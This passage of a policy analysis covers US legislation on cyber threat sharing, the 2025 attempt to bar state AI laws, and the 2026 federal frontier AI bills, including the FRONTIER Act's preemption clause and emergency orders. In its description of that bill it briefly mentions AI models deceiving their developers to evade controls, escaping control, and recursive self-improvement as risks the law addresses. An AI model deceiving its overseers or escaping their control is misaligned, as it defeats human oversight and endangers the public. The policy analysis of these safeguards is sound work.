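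Backdating can protect a company that took the risk of sharing information during the gap, but it cannot deliver a warning that another company withheld on legal advice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) points out that repeated short renewals make it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the act or plan around it. A new information exchange between hospitals or power companies might take a year to set up, but none of the three extensions guaranteed protection for more than eight months ahead.

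### The dispute over a renewal to 2035

A ten-year renewal has support from both parties and from the Trump administration. Peters has sponsored two bipartisan bills that would extend the act to 2035. One would change nothing else. The other, introduced during the 2025 shutdown, would also have covered the lapse retroactively and renamed the programme. The House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved its own version in 2025, with some changes, but the full House has not voted on it. The Great American AI Act, one of the AI bills of 2026, also included an extension.

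Paul has refused to support a long renewal unless it includes an amendment to "prevent the government from trying to restrict speech" by pressuring social media companies. He distrusts CISA because, under President Biden, it worked to counter what it considered disinformation, including posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Paul regards this work as censorship. The Biden administration denied that it restricted free speech and said it had ended.

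Peters accuses Paul of confusing the act with the agency. That is not quite fair, because the agency receives threat information from companies under the act, and a legislator may reasonably want limits on the agency before renewing the act. But Paul's amendment deals with officials' contacts with social media platforms, not with how threat information is used. As with the Duplication Scoring Act in 2023, he is using an expiry date to seek something he could not pass on its own.

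He is also in a stronger position than in 2023, when he could only deny the Senate a shortcut. As chairman, he can now decide whether his committee considers a renewal at all. Senate leaders could bypass the committee, but that would use up floor time and goodwill that they have so far been unwilling to give up. The act's supporters have therefore turned to the annual defence bill. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House version contains a ten-year extension and the Senate version does not, so negotiators from the two chambers will have to settle the matter.

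Thirty-five business groups urged those negotiators on 1 November to accept the House text. They argued that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws "at machine speed", which leaves defenders less time to warn each other. Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal of the existing text, so that Congress has time to update the act for AI. He would add definitions to cover threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy of it. A ten-year renewal would give companies more certainty, but it would remove the deadline that might prompt Congress to make that update.

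In early December 2026 the act was still in force, with less than a week to run. If the defence bill does not include a long renewal, Congress will have to use another bill before 11 December or let the protections lapse a third time. Committee leadership may change in January, because Peters is retiring and Paul could move to lead a different committee. That change might improve the act's chances of renewal more than another deadline would.

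## The 2025 attempt to bar state AI laws before a federal standard

In 2025, Republican leaders also tried to use must-pass bills to stop states from enforcing AI laws, first that year's main tax and spending bill and then the defence bill. Both attempts failed. President Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws and, in March 2026, asked Congress for an override with no end date.

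### The House's ten-year ban

The House passed the first version of the moratorium as part of the budget bill on 22 May 2025, by 215 votes to 214, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The text, reproduced in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Legislatures could still have passed such laws. Automated decision systems included any process based on data analytics that materially influenced a human decision by producing a score, classification or recommendation, so an ordinary credit score would probably have qualified.

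The ban did not apply to provisions with criminal penalties or to laws meant to ease the adoption of AI. Its supporters at the R Street Institute, a think tank, believed it also spared general consumer protection laws that treated AI like comparable products, an exception that the institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* calls crucial. This exception was doubtful because the House joined three conditions with "and". Read literally, the text spared a general law only if the law's main purpose and effect was also to help AI spread, and very few consumer protection laws meet that condition.

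The House proposed no federal rules for AI companies to replace the state laws. The same section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems, partly by buying AI. The advocacy group Public Citizen estimated that the ban would have blocked at least 200 state laws, on subjects from deepfakes to self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

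### The Senate's broadband condition

Republicans had put the ban in a reconciliation bill, a kind of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd Rule limits such bills to provisions about spending and revenue. The National Conference of State Legislatures argued in May that the ban could break this rule, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025).

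Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, responded on 5 June with a version that linked the ban to federal money for broadband. The committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race* gives his summary of a later draft, under which Congress would add $500 million to an existing broadband programme to help states deploy AI. Only states that accepted any of the new money would have to pause enforcement of their AI restrictions for ten years, an arrangement Cruz called voluntary.

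Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, disputed that. She argued that the government could withhold all of the broadband programme's existing $42.45 billion from states that kept their AI laws. By the end of June the two sides were arguing about a narrower point, which Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) explains. If a state took some of the new money and then enforced an AI law, the Commerce Department could withdraw the state's earlier broadband grant too. An equal share of the new money would have been about $10 million per state, far less than a state could have lost. Utah's earlier allocation, for example, was $317 million.

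Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, found a second way in which the pause was stronger than an ordinary grant condition. They concluded in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that companies could probably enforce the pause themselves, either by asking a federal court to declare a state law unenforceable or by raising it as a defence when a state sued them. A state that took the grant would then have faced a ban that any AI company could invoke, as well as the possible loss of the grant money. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, nevertheless approved the provision on 27 June.

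### The five-year compromise and the 99–1 vote

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, feared that the pause would suspend state laws protecting children and recording artists. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and to exempt certain laws, including those on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, deceptive business practices and people's rights over their names and voices. But these laws were exempt only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

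Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, thought this condition defeated the exemptions. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for example, protects performers against imitation and falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden on AI is disproportionate by design. A supporter's reply, R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, predicted the opposite problem, that states would disguise AI rules as general laws. Either way, courts might have spent much of the five years deciding which laws were exempt.

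The compromise collapsed within about a day. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal after his agreement with Blackburn failed. According to MeriTalk, Blackburn said that until Congress passed federal laws on children's safety and online privacy, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens".

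### The defence bill and the executive order

In November Trump urged Congress to put "one Federal Standard" in the defence bill or pass it separately. His AI adviser, David Sacks, led the effort to add preemption to the bill, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. On 24 November, Bullock (2025) noted in *AI Federalism* that nobody had published the text, so states could not tell which laws they would lose or whether federal rules would replace them. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise dropped the idea in early December. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* names Republican governors Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Ron DeSantis of Florida among those who had resisted it.

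Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. A president cannot override state law without authority from Congress, so the order used lawsuits, grants and existing statutes instead. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave these instructions:

- The Attorney General was to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they regulate interstate commerce unconstitutionally.
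- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days and make states with such laws ineligible for certain leftover broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies were to consider giving some grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".
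- The Federal Communications Commission was to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would preempt conflicting state laws.

Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* puts the leftover broadband money at $21 billion, far more than Cruz had offered. Only the last instruction could have led to a new federal duty for AI developers, and state law would have yielded only if the commission adopted a standard and had the legal power to do so. The other measures were meant to weaken state laws in the meantime. The order's stated reason was that the administration had to act against the most burdensome state laws "until such a national standard exists", which reverses conditional preemption, where state law yields only once the federal standard is in place.

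### The legislative framework of March 2026

The order also directed two presidential advisers to draft recommendations for Congress, and the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 20 March. The framework would let states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their control over where companies build data centres, and their rules on their own use of AI. But states could not regulate AI development, penalise developers for crimes that others commit with their models, or "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it.

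The framework proposes some federal rules. AI services that children are likely to use would need age checks and features to reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation, and Congress would consider protecting people against unauthorised digital copies of their voice or likeness. But these rules have little to do with how companies train and test their models, the area where the framework would restrict states most. For the most capable models, the White House asked only that national security agencies have the expertise to understand them and make plans to address any concerns. It opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI.

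CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, infers in *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* that the administration would prefer Congress to bar state rules on development without writing federal ones. That would be null preemption for most catastrophic risks, this time without an end date. Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reports that technology companies and investors praised the plan, while legislators in New York and California, which had passed the strictest safety laws for AI developers in 2025, criticised it.

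### The case for stopping the states first

Supporters of an early override pointed to the number of state proposals. R Street warned in June 2025 of more than 1,000 AI-related laws, but most of these must have been bills. MultiState's *Congress’ Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* counts 99 state laws enacted in 2024 and 61 more by mid-May 2025. A start-up may not be able to track that many laws, though a large company can. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, called the state-by-state rules a "complete barrier to entry". This concern is more persuasive for rules on hiring tools or chatbots than for safety laws on the most capable models, which few start-ups train.

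The argument from interstate commerce fits those models better. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so if California makes it change the model, people in Ohio get the changed version without having had a vote. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation compares this to the tolls that New York once charged ships passing through its waters. Fu and Phillips-Robins accept part of the argument in their Carnegie Endowment history. They find the case for federal regulation strongest in model development, but they think a universal override is probably unnecessary for now and that state experiments with transparency rules have near-term value.

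Cruz mainly argued that the country leading in AI would shape the world order, and that conflicting state laws could make the United States lose its lead to China. If he was right about the stakes, even a modest delay would matter. But he was predicting what state laws might do, and Bullock found in November 2025 that those in effect placed no significant burden on developers.

The supporters' best argument may be that early rules become permanent. Legislators write a law when they know little about a technology, companies and officials build their work around the law, and nobody has the time or the votes to repeal it. An essay in Lawfare observes that laws without sunset clauses tend to remain in force. It praises SB 53, California's 2025 safety law for frontier developers, for requiring regular reviews of its definitions, but calls the law an outlier. Bullock opposes broad early preemption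 but accepts that this risk strengthens the case for it. States could reduce the risk without federal preemption by putting expiry dates on their own AI laws. A temporary federal ban can also become permanent, as the internet tax ban did.

The ban had some Democratic as well as Republican support. A spokesman for Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, told the IAPP that Polis backed it, even though his state had passed one of the laws it was meant to stop.

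### The objections from state officials

State officials of both parties mostly opposed the ban. In June 2025, 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, asked Congress to remove it, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Forty attorneys general also objected, according to a statement by Cantwell (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). The National Conference of State Legislatures, a bipartisan body, opposed both the original ban and the five-year compromise.

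Opponents mainly objected that Congress would remove state protections without supplying any of its own. A New York state senator wrote that doing this would be especially dangerous while the technology was changing so quickly (New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*). In road safety, for example, a ban on enforcing state rules without a federal standard for automated driving could have left only juries to judge the software. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposed the compromise for this reason.

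Many of these opponents might have accepted preemption with a federal standard attached. Senators Cantwell and Blackburn led the effort to remove the ban, but Cantwell wanted Congress to set national standards for AI, and Blackburn wanted federal laws first. They therefore objected to the ban's timing and breadth more than to federal law sometimes overriding state law.

### What *Murphy* requires

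Some opponents also argued that the ban violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give Congress. Under *Murphy v. NCAA*, the 2018 sports betting case, a preemption provision must rest on one of Congress's constitutional powers and must regulate private actors, not states.

The House's ban on state AI laws was worded as an order to states. So was the airline statute, but the Supreme Court accepted it because in substance it gave airlines a federal right. Supporters of the ban could have claimed that it gave AI developers a similar right. Their claim would have been stronger if companies could enforce the ban in court, as Arnold and Bullock thought likely for the Senate text, although such enforcement was also a weakness under the Byrd Rule. Opponents could have answered that the airlines' right is subject to federal constraints and that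 the developers' right would have had almost none.

The Senate version relied mainly on Congress's power to set conditions on grants. States can normally refuse a grant, but in a 2012 case on Medicaid, the Supreme Court held that Congress may not threaten to withhold so much existing funding that states have no real choice. The constitutional risk therefore depended partly on whether states stood to lose $500 million or $42.45 billion. Congress could avoid most of the doubt under *Murphy* by regulating AI companies in the same statute that displaces state law.

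### Ball's three-year exchange

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, proposed such a statute in the autumn of 2025 in *Be It Enacted*, a post on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The statute would create two federal duties. Companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development would have to publish how they test for and reduce severe risks. Companies whose language models have more than a set number of monthly users would have to publish a "model specification", a document describing how they intend the model to behave, with an annex on children.

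The two thresholds cover different companies. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily on research and plans to release no product until it has built superintelligence, so it would have to disclose its safety work but not a product specification. Character.AI, which makes popular companion chatbots, would probably have to disclose a product specification but not its safety work.

In return, states could not enact laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. General laws on consumer protection, civil rights and privacy would still apply, and people could still sue under the common law. States could also regulate how schools or therapists use AI. The bar would end automatically after three years, but the federal duties would continue.

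Ball conceded that there was no national consensus on how to regulate AI, which makes it hard to know what to preempt. He favoured a pause because he thought the technology was too new for most legislation, and he trusted the courts to compensate people for harm in the meantime. Relying on the courts is reasonable when a chatbot gives one person bad advice, but it works poorly for a catastrophe, since the damages could exceed what any company can pay. But the four subjects do not obviously include safety testing, so a state might still have been able to require tests before a company released a dangerous model.

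### Bullock's reply

Bullock thought Ball's proposal struck roughly the right balance between excessive state regulation and premature preemption, and defined the laws it would affect better than any other public proposal. He mainly recommended that Congress displace state law only to the extent that Congress itself regulates the same matter. If it required transparency and protected whistleblowers at frontier developers, for example, it could override the parts of SB 53 on those two subjects and leave the rest of state AI law in place. Broader preemption would need a broader federal scheme, like the one for medical devices, which displaces much state law but also regulates the devices in great detail.

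He made an exception for deliberate deregulation. Congress may decide that nobody should regulate a well-understood activity, as it did with air fares in 1978, after decades of experience with aviation. Even then, it left alone state laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and much else. Supporters of the ban on state AI laws mostly said that federal rules would come later, not that AI should go unregulated.

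Ball's plan only partly meets Bullock's test. It would replace state disclosure laws with federal transparency duties, but it would also bar states from writing rules for developers on pricing, discrimination and mental health, and create no comparable federal rules. Bullock criticised the mental health category as too broad because it could block many harmless local laws.

He also suggested two years instead of three. When he wrote, ChatGPT had been public for just under three years, so a three-year pause would have lasted about as long as most people had known about such systems. A two-year pause would span only one regular session of a legislature that meets every other year, such as Texas's. But it would give companies little certainty, and Congress might extend it in spending bills, as it did with the cyber threat law.

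### Whether an early ban weakens Congress's reason to act

Bullock argued that barring state AI laws first makes a federal standard less likely. Outside reconciliation, Republicans usually needed the votes of at least seven Democratic senators to pass a bill in late 2025. AI companies wanted relief from state law and many Democrats wanted federal safety rules, so each side had something to trade. If Congress gave the companies a ten-year ban on state laws without requiring anything in return, the companies would have less reason to accept federal duties. Congress would also have fewer state laws to learn from.

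Supporters answered that a pause would give Congress time. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, the Consumer Technology Association wanted "space to establish a rational, unified national framework", and the National Retail Federation expected national standards that balanced innovation and safety. But the ban did not require Congress to adopt any such framework or standards. The internet tax ban, by contrast, came with a commission to write a plan, though the commission failed to produce an agreement.

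Supporters have a stronger answer in the record on privacy, where states have been free to legislate for two decades and Congress has still not passed a national law. State freedom may therefore help push Congress to act, but it is clearly not enough on its own.

Bullock complicated his own argument by also warning that if AI's dangers became obvious while states were powerless to act, the public might demand much harsher regulation than companies would otherwise have faced. Congress could still act in that case, but it might wait until after a disaster and then write the law in a hurry.

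An expiry date can restore some of the pressure on companies that a ban on state laws removes, as lenders found in 2003. Ten years was too long to have that effect. Few of the legislators who voted for the ban could count on being in office when it ended, and companies would have had little reason to offer concessions before the early 2030s. A ban of two or three years would lead to negotiations much sooner. Even then, states would have more bargaining power if the federal duties were already in force, because Congress could let the override of state law lapse without leaving companies unregulated.

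## The 2026 federal AI bills: from a three-year override to a narrower one

In 2026 members of both parties began writing the federal safety duties that the 2025 ban on state AI laws had lacked. Their first draft combined those duties with a three-year override of state law on AI development. A bill introduced seven weeks later would have overridden less state law, but with no end date. By December the leading proposals would have left stronger state laws in force.

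### The state laws at stake

Three states have passed safety laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act date from 2025, and Illinois has since added SB 315. All three laws require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and require developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, even though federal officials have opposed state regulation.

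SB 53 contains a small conditional provision of its own. Developers normally send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then satisfy California's reporting rule by declaring that it will follow the designated standard and doing so. A developer that makes this declaration but fails to meet the federal standard violates California law.

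This arrangement lets California decide when a federal standard should replace its own rule. The state can spare companies duplicate paperwork once a good federal standard exists, and it can withdraw the designation if that standard weakens. But the arrangement covers only incident reports, so developers would still have to publish a framework under California law. It would give companies one national rule only if every state with a safety law adopted it.

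### A draft in which everything expired together

In early June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft included several earlier bipartisan bills, on subjects from fraud to the energy use of data centres. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) notes that it would also have extended the cyber threat law through fiscal year 2035.

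The draft's frontier AI provisions would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks. According to ArcaMax, a news site, "large" meant more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. In return, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the override would last three years.

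DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says this language could have preempted all three state frontier laws. DLA Piper explains that the override did not apply after a company had deployed a model, or to laws of general applicability, so many other state laws, such as rules on companion chatbots, would have survived.

Courts would have had to decide what "specifically regulating the development" of a model means. California could have argued that SB 53 regulates disclosure, because it requires companies to publish how they manage risk but does not dictate how they train models. A company would have answered that a duty to write and follow a testing framework governs development in practice. Separating development from deployment would also have been difficult, because one framework covers a model both before and after release. A state might have kept the right to be told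 about accidents involving publicly released models but lost the power to require the framework meant to prevent them.

The federal transparency and audit duties would have expired on the same schedule as the override. If Congress had done nothing, the three state laws would have come back into force, but in the other 47 states nothing would have replaced the federal rules unless the legislature had passed its own.

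Ball's 2025 proposal would have kept the federal duties running after the override ended. Under the draft, the duties would have ended with the override, so both safety groups and companies would have needed a renewal. Congress might then easily have granted one in a spending bill without any review, as it did with the internet tax ban in 2014 and 2015.

### Why the first draft failed to satisfy safety groups

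Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its override. He told reporters that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" and pointed to state laws on child safety and consumer protection that did far more than the draft. But the draft seems to have left many such laws alone, so his principle applies better to the three frontier laws, which the draft could have suspended.

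Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. He still concluded that it would do more harm than good as written, because the override was so sweeping, and he urged Congress to fix it. He also described how quickly the politics had changed. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI before Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, which had unprecedented abilities in hacking and cyber defence.

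Whether Bullock was right about the balance depends on what states would have done during the three years. If they had only copied SB 53, a federal law with national reach and audits would probably have been worth the exchange. If they had passed stricter laws as models grew more capable, states would have lost much more under the override. California's proposals of November 2026, which include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, support Bullock's view.

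Besides safety groups, the draft's opponents included groups representing industry, civil society and labour, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The article still called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, two from each party, introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that going from draft to bill in seven weeks was fast for Congress on any subject. The bill, numbered H.R. 9925, went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

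Its duties increase with a developer's size. The revenue and spending figures in the table are totals for the previous three years.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
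| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also hire an independent verification organisation |

The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The verification organisation, which needs a licence from the Commerce Department, judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is loose, because a company that expects its model to cure diseases or transform the economy could justify a substantial risk of disaster.

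The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

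Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* had pointed out that the June draft's list of critical safety incidents omitted a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, which the state laws include. The sponsors borrowed this category from state law for the July bill. The bill would also go further than the state laws by counting the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, even if nobody had yet been harmed. The state laws generally require actual harm.

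States could enforce the federal rules even where they could no longer write their own. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue companies for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would take priority.

### The three subjects that Section 9 closes to states

Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects:

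- Risk transparency, meaning what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, including their frameworks and test results.
- Third-party auditing and verification of how developers manage those risks, including any requirement to get a certificate or approval before releasing a model.
- Incident reporting to any government body.

States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect children from harm caused by AI systems, and set rules for their own purchases. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the section as matching preemption to the functions the bill regulates. Bullock recommended nearly the same approach in 2025, and the bill comes much closer to it than the June draft did.

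On incident reporting, however, the override is broader than the federal duty. It covers incidents involving any "AI model" and protects anyone who builds one, while the federal duty applies only to frontier models. A state could not newly require the developer of a smaller model to report losing control of it, even though the developer would owe no federal report. The problem is smaller for the other two subjects, because the bill defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models.

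The bill leaves a second gap for companies that spend heavily but sell little. A developer must publish a framework only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending thresholds. Safe Superintelligence, which has no product on sale, could spend billions of dollars without crossing the revenue threshold. If it trained a large enough model, it would be a frontier developer, and Section 9 would stop states from newly requiring it to publish a framework, even though the federal bill would not require one. Ball's 2025 proposal avoided this gap by counting only spending.

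The Commerce Department could widen the first gap, because it may raise the computing threshold by regulation but may not lower it. If better methods let companies train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the federal duties.

Another limit on state law lies outside Section 9. People could still sue a developer under ordinary negligence law, but the licensed verification organisations would be immune from almost all claims over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity may persuade firms to enter a risky new business, but it also removes a major penalty for careless assessments, so the main deterrent would be the threat of losing a licence.

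### What counts as a "new" obligation

Whether SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 survive depends on what "new" means. If it means obligations that a state creates after the federal act becomes law, the three laws would stay in force, but states could add no further obligations in the three subjects. It could also mean obligations beyond those in the federal act, and much of the existing laws would then be preempted.

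The sponsors seem to have intended the second result. Their summary says the clause "is aimed at" closely related state statutes, and it names all three. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, however, writes that the federal framework would take precedence over "new state laws" on these subjects.

The text gives states the better argument. To block state medical device rules that went beyond federal ones, Congress wrote "different from, or in addition to", and the sponsors could have used those words here. A court applying the presumption against preemption would have another reason to spare the older laws. But Section 9 forbids states to "adopt or enforce" the obligations it describes, and a company could argue that the ban on enforcement would add little if it applied only to laws that states were already forbidden to pass. The company would also quote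 the summary, as both sides in the credit reporting dispute quote what legislators said in the 1990s.

Congress could settle the matter with a dated grandfather clause, like those in the chemicals law and the internet tax ban, but Section 9 has none. Even if a court let the three laws stand, each improvement a state later made to its law might count as a new obligation, and the law's protections could become outdated as the technology changed.

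### An override with no trigger and no expiry date

Section 9 sets no start or end date, so the override would take effect when the bill became law and last until Congress repealed it. Most of the federal duties would start later.

| Part of the bill | When it would start |
|---|---|
| Override of state law | On enactment |
| Public reports on new models | On enactment |
| System for reporting incidents to the Commerce Department | Within 180 days |
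| Rules on frameworks and on licensing verification organisations | Within 180 days |
| Safety frameworks and yearly audits | After one year, or 90 days after a company becomes large enough, whichever is later |

For the first year, no federal law would require a developer to have a safety framework. If the existing state laws survived, the damage would be limited, since developers covered by those laws would still have to follow them. If "new" meant anything beyond federal law, companies could stop publishing frameworks under state law up to a year before federal law required them to publish, which would be a brief form of null preemption.

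If the Commerce Department missed its deadline for writing rules, the gap could last longer for some duties. Large developers would still have to publish frameworks after a year, because the bill itself lists what a framework must contain. But the department could not license verification organisations until it had written the rules for doing so. If that took five years, as rulemaking sometimes does, the largest developers would have no licensed verifier to hire, and states could not impose new requirements for outside verification in the meantime. The chemicals law handles delay better, because a state regains its power to act when the EPA misses its deadline.

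Section 9 also provides no fallback if a court strikes down the federal duties. A developer might challenge the public reporting requirement as compelled speech. If it won and the rest of the act remained in force, states would still be barred from regulating a subject that federal law no longer covered. States would argue that Congress would never have passed the override without the duties, so the court must strike down both. The Supreme Court reasoned that way in *Murphy* when it struck down the whole sports betting statute after finding one part unconstitutional. States might also argue that, without the duties, the override no longer regulates private companies as *Murphy* requires. Both arguments have a fair chance of succeeding, but a state could spend years in court making them.

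Adding the words "in effect", from the vehicle safety law, would solve most of these problems. If Section 9 displaced state law only where a corresponding federal duty was in effect, state law would still apply during the gap in the first year, after a missed deadline and after a lost lawsuit. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, similarly asked for state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press statements.

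### Emergency orders that lapse after 45 or 90 days

The bill does put expiry dates on the government's power to stop a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would first issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of that request.

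A final order would require a written finding and would lapse after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, so a department that failed to finish its case in 45 days could no longer hold the model back unless the facts changed.

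Courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so the 45-day limit is a developer's main protection against an order based on weak evidence or political motives. Renewal depends on one official rather than both chambers of Congress, so an accidental lapse is much less likely than it was for Section 702 or the chemical plant rules.

However, when an order lapses, the company may resume whatever the order stopped, even if the danger has not passed. The bill makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the government could not use another statute while it prepared a better case. For a model that might help someone build a weapon, an order that stayed in force until the developer fixed the problem would be safer, provided the developer could promptly challenge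 it in court.

A state might want to step in when a federal order lapsed. Section 9 does not list stopping a model among the three subjects it closes to states, and the exclusivity rule names only federal officials. California's proposed emergency shutdowns might therefore survive. But a company could claim that a state shutdown order obstructed the federal scheme, and it would point out that the clause preserving state rules on AI use excludes obligations concerning a model's development or release. California's proposed independent monitors, by contrast, look like a new verification duty of the kind the bill forbids.

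### The response to the July bill

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as a risk-based national framework. The usual argument for uniformity is fairly strong here, because separate state audits of the same model could take scarce experts away from making it safer.

The narrower override won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, backed the FRONTIER Act, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The group's analyst Nicholas Garcia wanted binding rules that applied during a model's development as well as after its release.

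Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, liked the verification system because AI changes too fast for fixed rules. He argued that government should rely on competing verifiers who answer for real-world outcomes. The bill only partly fits that argument, since it makes the verifiers immune from most lawsuits over those outcomes. Freedman's concern about fixed rules also applies to the override, which would have fixed the division of power between Congress and the states when nobody knew what the next models could do.

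The July bill would have overridden state law on a much narrower range of subjects than the June draft, but the override would not have expired. The draft would have returned the states' powers after three years unless Congress voted otherwise. Under the July bill, states would have lost that guaranteed chance to renegotiate, and developers would have gained permanent protection in the three subjects that matter most for catastrophic risk. That may be a good trade for a state content with laws like SB 53, but a state that expects to need stronger laws soon would do better under a broad override that ends.

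AI companies differed in what they asked for. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that the draft might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was, and that passing it could forestall stronger rules later.

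### Stalled talks in the autumn

None of the proposals moved quickly after the summer. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. In the Senate, Republican leader John Thune worked on a bill with Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected senators from both parties to introduce a safety bill as early as the following week.

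*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that by 9 October the Thune and Klobuchar bill still looked far from a deal. Democrats expected to do well in the November elections, and some feared that Republicans would use the last weeks of the old Congress to force through a bill of their choosing, possibly the FRONTIER Act. This gave Democrats a reason to set out what they wanted before January, and several did.

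### Three bills that leave stronger state laws standing

In November, Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a federal floor. It also adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor on its own (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

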